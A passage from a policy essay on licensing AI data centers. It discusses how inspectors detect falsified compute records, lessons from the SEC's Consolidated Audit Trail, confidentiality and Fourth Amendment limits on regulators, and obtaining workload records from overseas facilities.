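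Matching results aren't enough if the operator wrote the code to deceive the inspector. Baker and colleagues warn that a supposed training program could copy the next snapshot from its "data" without calculating anything. An operator could also declare the same work twice, or pad the declared code with useless calculations it never ran, and use the spare hours for something else. The inspector therefore has to look for duplicate jobs and examine the code before trusting the result.

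### Signs of bad records

Some records deserve a closer look even when the hashes match and the hours add up. Each warning sign can have an innocent cause:

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in readings or sequence numbers | A failed sensor or a software update | Work orders, and whether neighboring racks have the same gap |
| Round numbers | A contract for a fixed block of accelerators | Scheduler logs and repair records for the same days |
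| Late entries | A network outage or a backlog of deliveries | The checkpoint inside each entry, and whether other sources were late too |
| Clock changes | Daylight saving time or a replaced battery | Time from the witnesses' checkpoints |
| Identical readings on different days | A sensor that has stuck at one value | The raw readings and the rack's electricity meter |

The example job's 129.6 million accelerator-hours is exactly 60,000 accelerators multiplied by 2,160 hours, as if none of them had failed in 90 days. That number is plausible on a bill for reserved machines, but in a record of actual use it would suggest that somebody had calculated it instead of measuring it.

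In 1999, a member of the quality-control team at British Nuclear Fuels' Sellafield site noticed that measurements of fuel pellets were similar across batches. Workers had copied them from earlier batches instead of taking new ones. Software could search accelerator readings for copied stretches, although a careful forger would add small random changes to hide the copying.

A pattern of gaps is usually more informative than a single gap. One rack with a six-hour gap probably had a fault. If 800 racks lost their readings every weekend while the site's electricity use stayed high, the operator would have much more to explain.

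### Interviews and findings

Interviews can reveal facts missing from the logs. A technician may remember which halls were hot in April, and an engineer on one of the two declared jobs will probably know if another team was training the same model. Baker and colleagues suggest asking employees to check the parts of the operator's declaration that cover their own work. The inspector should interview them separately, away from the company's offices, and for equal lengths of time so that managers can't tell who reported something.

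Rewards might encourage employees to report violations despite the risk to their careers. The SEC, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. But a company might limit a secret project to a few loyal people, so Baker and colleagues consider the value of interviews uncertain.

The written findings should state what the inspector compared, how large each discrepancy was and what explanation the operator gave. If the operator traces 5 million of the 6 million unexplained hours to a cooling failure and has repair bills to support it, the findings should still list the other million as unexplained. Recording the hash of the signed report in the operator's log would prevent either side from changing the report later without detection.

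Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to unclear evidence. The inspector would first ask for clarification, then examine the suspect area more intensively, and if necessary look directly at the company's code. In extreme cases, the regulator could order a pause while it investigates. A pause would cost the operator so much in lost rent that it makes sense only if waiting would be dangerous.

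### How many inspectors

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* estimates that about 232 inspectors could check chips worldwide for training runs of about 10²⁵ operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 nuclear inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each with hardware that logs snapshots of its work, and inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year.

A national regulator with 30 licensed facilities would need far fewer. If each yearly inspection took five people four weeks, including preparation, the total would be 600 weeks of work. About 14 inspectors could do that, and follow-up and alarms might require another 14. These numbers are guesses until someone runs a trial inspection.

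Expertise may be harder to find than staff. The SEC missed Madoff's fraud in five examinations and investigations. Its inspector general found that one examination team consisted entirely of lawyers, and one member said the team had little experience with share and options trading.

An inspection team for a data center would need an accountant, a hardware technician, someone who understands the log software and someone who has run large training jobs. Most people who have run such jobs work for the companies the regulator would inspect. The regulator would have to pay enough to hire some of them, and keep them away from their former employers' sites for a few years.

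## Deciding who holds the records: lessons from the securities Consolidated Audit Trail

An inspector who finds nothing wrong at one site may still miss a training run that a developer has spread over three operators. To find it, a regulator has to put the three operators' records together, and how easily it can do that depends on who holds them. A license could use any of these designs:

| Design | What the operator holds | What the regulator holds |
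|---|---|---|
| On request | All its records | Nothing until it asks |
| Central repository | Its own copy | A full copy of every operator's records |
| Summary deposit | All its records | Checkpoints of each operator's log and a short summary of each large job |

US securities regulators have used something like each of these. Their central repository is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of almost every order for US stocks and stock options. Its history is probably the best available evidence of what such a repository costs and what it is useful for.

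### From blue sheets to one database

For decades the SEC and the exchanges asked brokers for trading data on forms called blue sheets, after the color of the paper. An electronic version dates from the late 1980s and is still in use. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that blue sheets cover only completed trades. That makes them useless for detecting spoofing, in which a trader moves the price by placing orders and then cancelling them. Regulators also have to know which brokers to ask. Fortune (2016) reported that the SEC had some early success finding insider trading by searching trading data, but that collecting the data only as needed limited what it could find.

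On 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash," US stock indexes lost almost $1 trillion within minutes before largely recovering. SEC and CFTC staff needed until 30 September to publish a full account. Exchanges and brokers kept separate audit trails. To merge two of them, staff had to translate both into one format and then find a field they shared.

In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build a single audit trail together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and in January 2017 they hired Thesys Technologies, a trading-technology company. The exchanges began reporting a year late. In 2019 they replaced Thesys with FINRA, and the SEC proposed requiring the exchanges and FINRA to publish an implementation plan and quarterly progress reports. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024.

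The CAT still doesn't include futures, even though the official account of the 2010 crash gave a central role to one very large sale of stock-index futures. A central repository for AI computing would have a similar gap if developers could train models at sites that didn't need a license.

### Ten times the records, four times the cost

Judge Brasher (2025), in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, compares the cost of building the CAT with the SEC's estimate. The SEC's concept release has the figures for volume and yearly costs:

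| | SEC's or plan's estimate, 2016 | Actual or budgeted |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
| Running it for a year | About $55.8 million | Over $248 million in the 2025 budget, about $156 million in the 2026 budget |
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |

The 2024 total comes to about 611 billion records a day over 252 trading days. Much of the growth came from options quotes, which rose from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. These figures leave out what brokers spent on their own reporting systems. Citadel Securities (2025) puts that spending in the billions of dollars, though the company had already fought the CAT's funding in court and had an interest in a high figure.

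Both data volume and governance contributed to the overruns. The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT and vote on its budget, while brokers pay much of the cost and have only an advisory role. FINRA complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges controlled 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else.

The SEC has since cut costs partly by keeping data for less time. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) describes a 2025 order that reduced the retention period from six years to five and allowed the deletion of options quotes after one year. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) cut the period to three years, imposed a spending cap and estimated that the amendment would save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. A computing repository that collected every accelerator reading could face the same pressure to cut costs, and the ten-year period proposed earlier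 for workload records might be shortened as a result.

### A case that needed two sets of records

The best-known use of the CAT so far is in the case against Lawrence Billimek, a trader at the asset manager Nuveen, and Alan Williams, a retiree. Billimek told Williams what Nuveen was about to buy or sell, and Williams traded first. The SEC says its staff used the CAT to uncover the trading, which brought in more than $47 million. Both men pleaded guilty in 2023. According to ThinkAdvisor (2025), Billimek received almost six years in prison, and the case was one of the first criminal prosecutions based on CAT data.

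Williams's broker could see a customer who kept making money, and Nuveen's brokers could see large orders. Neither would have noticed anything suspicious without the other's records. The timing of the trades connected them, and daily totals would have hidden that timing.

One good case doesn't show that the database is worth $156 million a year. In its concept release, the SEC asked the public whether regulators needed it at all. The exchanges answered that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). By then FINRA had retired the older audit trail that the CAT replaced for most stock orders.

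### Following a customer from broker to broker

The 2016 plan would have collected customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The SEC dropped the Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, before most customer data had arrived, and substituted a CAT Customer ID. Each broker applies a fixed formula to the Social Security number and sends only the result. A separate part of the CAT converts that result into the ID. A person therefore has the same ID at every broker, and the Social Security number never enters the database.

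The broker's formula alone would protect Social Security numbers no better than the unsalted hashes discussed earlier, so the second transformation has to use something secret. The March 2026 amendment allows a revised method of generating the IDs.

In February 2025 the SEC also exempted the exchanges from collecting the names, addresses and years of birth of US individuals. It was worried about the damage a breach could do, and investigators could still get those details from brokers. The SEC had reason to worry, because in 2017 it had disclosed that hackers had broken into EDGAR, its system for company filings. Prosecutors later charged several people with trading on what the hackers stole. The CAT also faced strong political opposition. Citadel Securities quotes Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda calling it something "one would expect to find in a dystopian surveillance state."

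In January 2026 the SEC made the exemptions permanent and extended them to foreign individuals and to companies. It also let the exchanges delete the personal data they already had. An investigator who sees a suspicious pattern under one ID must now ask the brokers who the customer is. The CAT has in effect gone back to the on-request design for personal data, while the trades stay in the central database.

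Another SEC rule is a simpler model for computing. A trader who buys and sells at least two million shares or $20 million of stock in a day, or ten times that in a month, must register with the SEC as a large trader. The SEC assigns the trader a number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses. Trades by companies the trader controls count toward the total, and brokers must watch for large traders who haven't registered.

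A license could require developers to register if they expected to use more than 10²⁴ operations a year across all operators, including use by companies they control. At the example facility, that is about 694,000 accelerator-hours, or $1.4 million at the assumed price of $2 an hour, so registration would not burden small customers. Each operator would put the developer's registration number on its workload records. A developer that used several operators without registering would commit an offense much easier to prove than an illegal training run.

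### Who pays and who decides

The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities challenged the SEC's 2023 order on funding the CAT. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside for two reasons. First, the SEC let the exchanges pass their whole share of the cost on to brokers without justifying the change from earlier plans to divide it. Second, the SEC refused to update its 2016 economic analysis, even though the system had cost about eight times the top estimate to build. The court didn't decide whether the CAT itself was lawful. Plaintiffs in a separate class action in Texas dispute the SEC's authority to require the CAT.

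The SEC approved a new funding order in March 2026. The exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers each pay a third, and the exchanges may not create a new fee that passes their third directly to brokers. Brokers' payments end after March 2028. The same two challengers went back to court, and the Eleventh Circuit (2026) refused in July to suspend the order.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC would repeal Rule 613 and require exchanges and brokers to send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor. Congress would fund this, but the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which will probably pass them on. Exchanges and brokers would also have to keep copies of the data they reported for at least three years. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's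 *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Accounting Today reported in August that the changes were unlikely before late 2027.

SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the overruns on flawed funding and insular governance. The trade association had urged the SEC to pay for the system from its own budget. The argument is reasonable, although SIFMA's members would benefit, because an agency that has to ask Congress for the money has more reason to consider which data it needs. Conservative critics had wanted to go further, and CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* notes that Project 2025, a policy program to which SEC Chairman Paul Atkins contributed, called for abolishing the CAT.

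Industry ownership would be even less suitable for computing. The largest cloud companies also develop AI models or have close ties to companies that do, so a jointly owned repository could expose each company's training records to its rivals. If a central repository is necessary, the government should run and pay for it.

### How computing differs from trading

The on-request design would work much better for computing than it did for stocks because far fewer companies are involved. The SEC oversees about 3,500 brokers, while 30 licensed facilities might belong to a dozen operators. A regulator could send a question to every operator in an afternoon.

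There are also few large jobs. The example facility can do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, which is enough for at most 1,260 jobs of 10²⁴ operations. Thirty such sites could run about 38,000, and a year's records of those jobs would fit in a spreadsheet. Accelerator readings are a different matter. One reading per accelerator per second at 30 sites comes to

30 × 100,000 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³ readings a year,

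or 95 trillion, close to the 109 trillion records the CAT took in during 2022. A central repository for computing would be small or enormous depending on whether it included the readings.

Centralizing records may not make them available much faster. The CAT has until 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after a trade to link all the events in an order's history, so a license that gave operators five business days to produce a record would be about as fast.

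The lack of a standard format is a problem for any design, but worst for a central repository. Exchanges and brokers both record an order's price, size and time, yet the CAT's designers still had to write detailed technical specifications for reporting them. Data center operators use different schedulers, and "utilization" has several meanings. Agreeing on a dozen fields for a job summary would take far less work than standardizing every log.

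When a broker passes an order to an exchange, both report the handover, and the CAT matches the two reports. But if a developer moves a half-trained model from one operator to another, the two operators may not know about each other. A central repository could link the two jobs automatically only if the developer gave them the same run number or the records contained some other clue.

### The espionage risk

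Foreign intelligence services would want a full set of frontier training records. The records would show when each developer started a new model, how many chips it used and how efficiently it ran them, along with the chips' locations and serial numbers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Keeping those records in one place had made them useful to both the government and spies.

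Keeping records at 30 sites doesn't prevent theft. If each site had a 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent.

But each breach would expose only one site's records, while a breach of a central repository with the same 2 percent risk would expose every site's records at once. The repository would also add to the existing risk, because operators would still hold their own records, which they need to run their businesses.

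Replacing customers' names with numbers would protect their identities less than it does in the CAT, which covers millions of investors. Only a few companies can afford 60,000 accelerators for 90 days, so a spy could often guess the name. Even a file of summaries would therefore be sensitive, and the regulator would have to guard it closely.

### What only a central repository does well

The main advantage of a central repository is that a regulator can find activity split across firms without suspecting any of them beforehand. In the earlier example, a developer divided a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among three operators to stay under the 10²⁶ threshold. What the regulator could find depends on how the developer hides it:

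| What the developer does | On request | Summary deposit | Central repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents under its own name | Only if the regulator asks all three operators | Yes, by adding up the jobs under its number | Yes |
| Rents through subsidiaries with a declared parent | Only if the regulator asks about the parent | Yes, if the summaries name the parent | Yes |
| Rents through shell companies that pay from one bank account | Unlikely | Yes, if the summaries include a coded account number | Yes, if the operators recorded the account |
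| Rents through shell companies with nothing in common on paper | Very unlikely | Possibly, from restart times | Possibly, from restart times and detailed readings |
| Moves one of the three jobs to an unlicensed site | No | No | No |

The coded account number would work like the CAT Customer ID. Each operator would apply the same formula to the account number, and the regulator would apply a second, secret formula to the result, so that it could see matches without holding a list of bank accounts. A careful developer would avoid an exact match by opening several accounts.

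Restart times would be harder to disguise. If three groups of accelerators are training one model and must constantly exchange updates, a crash in one group soon stops the others. Large runs crash often; Meta's had 419 interruptions in 54 days. Three supposedly unrelated jobs that stopped and restarted together hundreds of times would need an explanation, much as Williams's trades did. A list of 400 restart times takes up about three kilobytes, small enough to include in a summary. Nobody appears to have tested this check on real training jobs, and it would fail if the developer used a method that let each group continue alone for days.

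Summaries should therefore allow most of the linking that a central repository does when the regulator has anticipated the pattern. They would be poorly suited to finding patterns nobody expected. For example, an investigator who wanted to compare temperature readings across every operator might find them in a central repository but would not find them in the summaries.

Securities regulators already use some summaries to decide whom to question. Clearing companies, which settle trades, send regulators daily reports of trades and positions. The SEC's concept release says that these reports usually contain too little detail to be more than a starting point for finding the firms to contact. For computing, a starting point may be enough, because there would be few firms to contact.

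### The case for each design

The on-request design is the cheapest and gives the government the least information. It suits a regulator that mainly investigates known incidents, such as a break-in traced to one site. With only a dozen operators, the regulator could also ask all of them for the same list every quarter, which would be nearly the same as collecting summaries. The design's main weakness is that an operator could change the records before handing them over, and the regulator would hold no checkpoint to compare them with.

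A central repository gives the best protection against an operator that destroys its records or goes out of business, because the regulator already has a copy. It also lets investigators search without revealing to an operator that they are interested in one of its customers, which matters when the operator is a suspect. These advantages would justify a central copy of the customer files and job records if the regulator could keep spies out, but the experience of the SEC and the Office of Personnel Management suggests that it shouldn't count on being able to.

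Summary deposit seems the best choice for a first license. The regulator would hold enough information to add up a developer's computing across operators, and the checkpoints would show whether the detailed records had changed before it asked for them. Each operator should also encrypt a second copy of its records and leave it with an outside company, in case the originals disappear. Operators could send summaries every week while a job was running, because a quarterly summary might arrive after a 50-day run had finished.

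Mistakes would also be easier to correct with this design. If the summaries lacked a useful field, the regulator could order operators to supply it from records going back up to ten years. By contrast, the SEC spent six years removing personal data that the CAT's designers had planned to collect, and removing it would not have helped if someone had already stolen it.

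## Protecting confidential workload records

A regulator that holds only a short summary of each large job still has information that rivals would pay for. The summary contains no code or data, but a competitor could use it to estimate the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is that training is most efficient at about 20 tokens per weight. Combined with the earlier estimate of six operations per weight for each token, a model with *N* weights takes

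6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² operations.

For the 90-day job's 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, that gives about 1.25 trillion weights and 25 trillion tokens. If the model really had a trillion weights and trained on 31 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, the competitor's guess would be about a quarter too high for weights and a fifth too low for tokens.

The end date also shows a thief when there will be finished weights to steal. Utilization reveals a developer's costs, since the 90-day job costs $259 million at 40 percent of peak but would cost $207 million at 50 percent. A thief could compare the firmware versions in the inventory with published security flaws.

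Traders would care most about changes in reservations. If the operator's largest customer cut its booking for the next 90 days from 60,000 accelerators to 20,000, the operator would lose about $173 million in rent. Anyone who learned of the cut before shareholders did could short the operator's stock. The STOCK Act of 2012 bars federal employees from trading on nonpublic information they get through their jobs, and a license should apply the same ban to the regulator's contractors.

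Inference metadata can also expose a customer's plans. If a law firm sent twice its usual number of requests every night for two weeks, someone who knew its clients might guess that one of them was about to announce a merger.

### What US law protects

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by dropping the lower courts' requirement of proof that disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm." The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked for each grocery store's sales to people using food stamps.

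The Department of Justice's case summary *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* explains the Supreme Court's newer test for confidentiality under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court didn't decide whether that promise is necessary, so a license should include one in writing.

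Keeping records with the operator also helps protect them from public records requests. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not agency records, even though the government had funded the study and had a right to obtain the data. Under the summary deposit design, the public could therefore request the summaries but not the detailed records, unless an inspector took copies.

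Exemption 4 allows, but doesn't require, an agency to keep a secret. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, known as the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal one without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. The information it protects includes a company's operations, "style of work," confidential statistics and income, which should cover most of a workload record. But prosecutors must prove that the employee knew the information was confidential, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. The Act doesn't mention ordinary contractors, so a license would need to cover them separately.

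Export law has a more suitable clause in the U.S. Code, which requires the Commerce Department to withhold information it obtains through license applications, enforcement and any "recordkeeping or reporting requirement," unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The clause presumably protects the monthly chip reports under the November rule. It wouldn't protect records collected under a separate domestic license, so Congress would have to write a similar clause for those.

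Suspicious activity reports have the strictest protection. A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed one, and anyone who willfully reveals a report, or that it exists, can be imprisoned for up to five years. The bank is also immune from lawsuits over the report.

All four protections have gaps:

| Protection | In litigation | In Congress | Between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption 4 | A court can still order the agency to produce the records | The exemption gives no ground for refusing Congress | No restriction |
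| Trade Secrets Act | A court order can authorize disclosure | Committees can usually get the information | Some restriction, which other laws can lift |
| Export clause | A court may order production under seal | A committee's chair or senior minority member can ask for the information | Commerce can share it with other agencies |
| Suspicious activity reports | The report stays secret, but the bank's underlying records don't | The Treasury has let committee staff read reports | Hundreds of agencies can search them |

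Sharing between agencies is probably the largest gap. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* interprets the older version of the export clause as barring disclosure to the public, but not to law enforcement or intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*, part of the law on chemical weapons inspections, goes further and requires officials to share what they collect with other agencies to enforce "any other law." If a developer reported its computing under such a clause, tax authorities might use the figures. A data center license should limit sharing to national security and serious crimes, and require a log of each transfer.

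Congress is harder to restrict, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. A committee could read the records at the regulator's office instead of receiving copies.

Legal penalties haven't stopped leaks or theft. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, an adviser at FinCEN, gave suspicious activity reports to a BuzzFeed News reporter and was sentenced to six months in prison in 2021. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had been reading its staff's email, which included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The intruders had reportedly been in the email system since 2023 and had access to about 150,000 messages. Because the breach involved ordinary email, protecting a regulator's main database isn't enough. Its systems should also prevent staff from attaching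 workload records to messages.

### The government's power to demand records

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and four Supreme Court cases suggest how it would apply to a licensed facility. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's recordkeeping rules, reasoning that requiring a bank to keep records is not a search because the government still needs legal process to see them. The Court also rejected the banks' challenge to the requirement that they report large cash transactions. But Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, warned in a concurrence that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult questions, since payments can reveal a person's associations and beliefs.

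A duty to record training jobs or summarize large jobs by companies therefore seems safe. But a duty to send the regulator a list of every person's chatbot use would be much closer to the extension Powell had in mind.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a suspected bootlegger had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the canceled checks and deposit slips investigators had obtained from his banks, because he had voluntarily given the banks that information. Under this "third-party doctrine," a developer that rents accelerators probably can't object when the operator hands over records of the developer's hours and payments.

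*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from wireless carriers without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, because location records reveal far more than checks do and people can hardly avoid creating them. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the ruling to location data that Google stores, even when the data covers only two hours. The majority compared the data to emails and documents that a user regards as private even though they are on Google's servers.

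Prompts and outputs resemble emails much more than canceled checks, so officials should expect to need a warrant for them. The Supreme Court also rejected the argument that obtaining a small extract from an all-encompassing database is too minor to count as a search. That reasoning could apply to a 12-month log of everyone's inference metadata, though the log would show when people used a model, not where they were. It is less relevant to a company that negotiated a contract for 60,000 accelerators.

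Lower courts may disagree about whether the third-party doctrine covers prompts. Fallon (2026) warns companies holding customer data that the law is still changing. In 2025 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Fallon cites the ruling as a sign that some courts still apply the third-party doctrine aggressively. The later decision in *Chatrie* weakens that position, but it didn't involve web searches or chatbots.

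The fourth case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), protects the business that holds the records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers for 90 days and show them to police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement to give police immediate access because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they complied. The hotels hadn't challenged the duty to keep the registers.

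The Court has recognized an exception for "closely regulated" industries, but in *Patel* it listed only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. A government could argue that licensed AI facilities should be the fifth. The argument might succeed, but the Court didn't treat hotels as closely regulated even though they also need licenses.

A license could avoid the dispute by giving the operator a day to challenge a demand for records before any penalty applies. In *Patel*, the Court suggested that police worried about tampering could guard the register while the hotel sought review. The witnesses' checkpoints would give workload records similar protection. Accelerators are easier to move, so the regulator should get an administrative warrant before a surprise count. The Court approved such warrants for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978),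 and a judge can issue one without notifying the company.

### Usage figures and compelled decryption

In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) distinguishes reports of objective usage figures from demands for encrypted content. Providers already record processing power and training time for business reasons, much as telephone companies record the numbers people dial. Lu expects courts to hold that the Fourth Amendment does not protect these figures but does protect encrypted data that customers store in the cloud.

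Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow mandatory disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A report that a job ran for 90 days on 60,000 accelerators would qualify. A statement about whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks might not, because it would be the operator's judgment, often about data the operator can't see.

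Lu's most contested argument is that a law forcing providers to write decryption software would compel speech. Apple argued this in 2016, when a judge ordered it to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court settled the issue. Some scholars reply that encryption code is purely functional. Lu answers that cloud companies' encryption also expresses their public commitment to privacy. This seems unconvincing, since a company could say the same of almost any feature it advertises. Lu's stronger objection is that a back door would expose every customer's data to find a few offenders. A license that makes tenants record their own encrypted jobs doesn't need a back door anyway.

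Automated scanning of prompts is a more immediate problem. Courts have allowed technology companies to search customers' files for child abuse images because the companies chose to do so for their own reasons. Lu warns that if a statute required the search, a court might treat the company as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search. Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed.

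The compromise proposed earlier for inference requests depends on automated scanning, so it matters how a license treats scanning. The license could require a provider to report serious misuse it knows about, but let the provider decide whether to scan. Officials should get a warrant before reading any individual's text, whether or not a scan has flagged it.

### Contracts that forbid disclosure

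Operators also promise their customers confidentiality. Lu notes that Amazon discloses customers' content only when a law or a binding government order requires it, and that Microsoft responds only to valid legal process. Colocation contracts may even forbid the operator from naming its tenants.

A private contract can't override a statutory duty, and most confidentiality clauses make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. But these clauses often oblige the operator to warn the customer first. The exception may also cover only compelled disclosures, so an operator that voluntarily reported a suspicion could be sued. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government.

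A license should therefore state exactly which reports are mandatory and void any contract term that prevents them. It should let a judge delay the warning to the customer during an investigation, and protect operators that report in good faith, as banking law does. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives employees some protection if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official to report a suspected crime.

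### Limiting what the regulator sees

The simplest technical protection is to leave the detailed records at the facility. Countries have long been able to ask the International Atomic Energy Agency to examine especially sensitive design information on site instead of taking it to Vienna. Data center inspectors could likewise read job records on the operator's premises and leave with only their notes and hashes. This would work for checking one site, but not for adding up a developer's jobs across several operators.

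The regulator can set tiers of access to the summaries it holds. An analyst might see only totals under each developer's registration number. An investigator with a case number could see individual jobs, and only a court order would give access to a customer's text. The system would record each query, with the official's name and reason, in an append-only log that an outside reviewer checks.

The FBI's experience suggests that such logs work if someone reads them and acts. A court opinion released in 2023 found that FBI staff had improperly searched a foreign-intelligence database more than 278,000 times. The logs exposed this misuse but hadn't prevented it. The FBI tightened its rules, including by requiring written reasons for searches about Americans. Those searches fell from roughly 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, although one large cyber investigation had inflated the 2021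 figure.

Aggregation means releasing only totals for several companies. Statistical agencies have done this for decades, but it protects confidentiality poorly when there are few companies. Suppose three developers used 190 million, 130 million and 10 million accelerator-hours, and the regulator published the total of 330 million. The largest developer could subtract its own hours and get 140 million for the other two. If it knew that one of them was very small, it could estimate its main rival's hours to within about 8 percent.

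Zero-knowledge proofs, which Shavit thought too costly for checking training transcripts, are better suited to simple questions about totals. An operator can lock a job's total, *x*, inside a *commitment*:

*C* = *gˣhʳ*,

where *g* and *h* are public values and *r* is a secret random number. The arithmetic uses a system in which nobody can practically work back from *C* to *x* or find a different total that fits. Multiplying commitments from three operators gives

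*C*₁*C*₂*C*₃ = *g*^(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) × *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃),

which is a commitment to the sum. The developer, who knows all the totals and random numbers, can then prove that the sum is below 10²⁶ without revealing it. The developer in the earlier example, which split 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations among three operators, couldn't produce the proof.

Simple proofs like this already work at scale. The cryptocurrency Monero has used them since 2017 to hide the amounts in its transactions. These proofs don't show that the committed totals are true, or that the developer didn't also rent through a shell company, so inspectors would still have to check the records.

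Proving that a whole training run happened as declared is far harder. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger, and training it takes many thousands of steps. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing sensitive data, though the regulator would again have to trust the chip maker. For a first license, the most practical choices are reading detailed records on site and logging every query of the summaries.

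### The objection from public scrutiny

Secrecy can also protect a negligent operator, or a regulator that is too friendly with it. Justice Stephen Breyer raised this concern in his partial dissent in *Argus Leader*. He thought an agency should have to show that disclosure would cause genuine economic harm. Otherwise, he wrote, "a tool used to probe the relationship between government and business" would be unavailable whenever both preferred secrecy.

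Justice Neil Gorsuch replied for the majority that Congress had wanted a balance, and that companies need assurances before they will give the government useful information. This argument is less convincing for a license, because the operator must provide the records with or without those assurances. A better argument for confidentiality is that an operator who expected its records to be published would put as little as possible in them, and that foreign intelligence services would read anything made public.

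Neither reply justifies keeping everything secret. According to *Disclosure of information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the government generally withholds information in arms export license applications, but the Arms Export Control Act keeps the countries, types and quantities of licensed weapons public unless the President decides otherwise. The defense production chapter of the U.S. Code also allows officials to publish anonymized information when that serves national security.

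A data center regulator could publish a list of licensed facilities, the date of each inspection, the share of accelerator-hours left unexplained, and any penalties. It could also report how many times its own staff and other agencies had searched the records. Job summaries could become public after five years, when most of their commercial value would be gone, unless the developer showed that a particular field was still sensitive.

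## Reaching records held at data centers abroad

Suppose that in the earlier example of a training run split across three sites, two sites are in the US and the third is in Malaysia, where a local company runs it. The customer on the Malaysian site's account is a company in Singapore. A US regulator has summaries of the jobs at the two US sites and suspects that a job at the Malaysian site belongs to the same run. The regulator needs that job's record, including its restart times, but has no direct authority over the operator or the customer.

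### Consent given before the chips ship

The fastest way to get records from a data center abroad is through terms the operator accepted in order to buy its chips. An export license or supply contract could require the operator to produce any job record within, say, five business days.

The US government has already attached similar conditions to chips. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* describes a 2024 program under which approved data centers abroad could receive advanced chips without a license for each shipment. In return, they accepted a security review and a duty to report. Under the export regulations, companies approved this way must also let US officials review their records, on site if asked. For certain chip exports to China, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the applicant to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other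 countries, or whose ultimate parent is in one of them.

The chip agreements with the Gulf states are larger but less informative. In May 2025 the United States agreed to allow major exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with what an advisory on Mondaq calls "strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of end users." That November the Commerce Department authorized G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, again with security and reporting conditions. These descriptions don't specify which records the companies must keep, how long they must keep them, or whether US officials may see a customer's jobs. A company could satisfy a general reporting duty with a list of chips and customers, so a license condition should name the fields of the job record.

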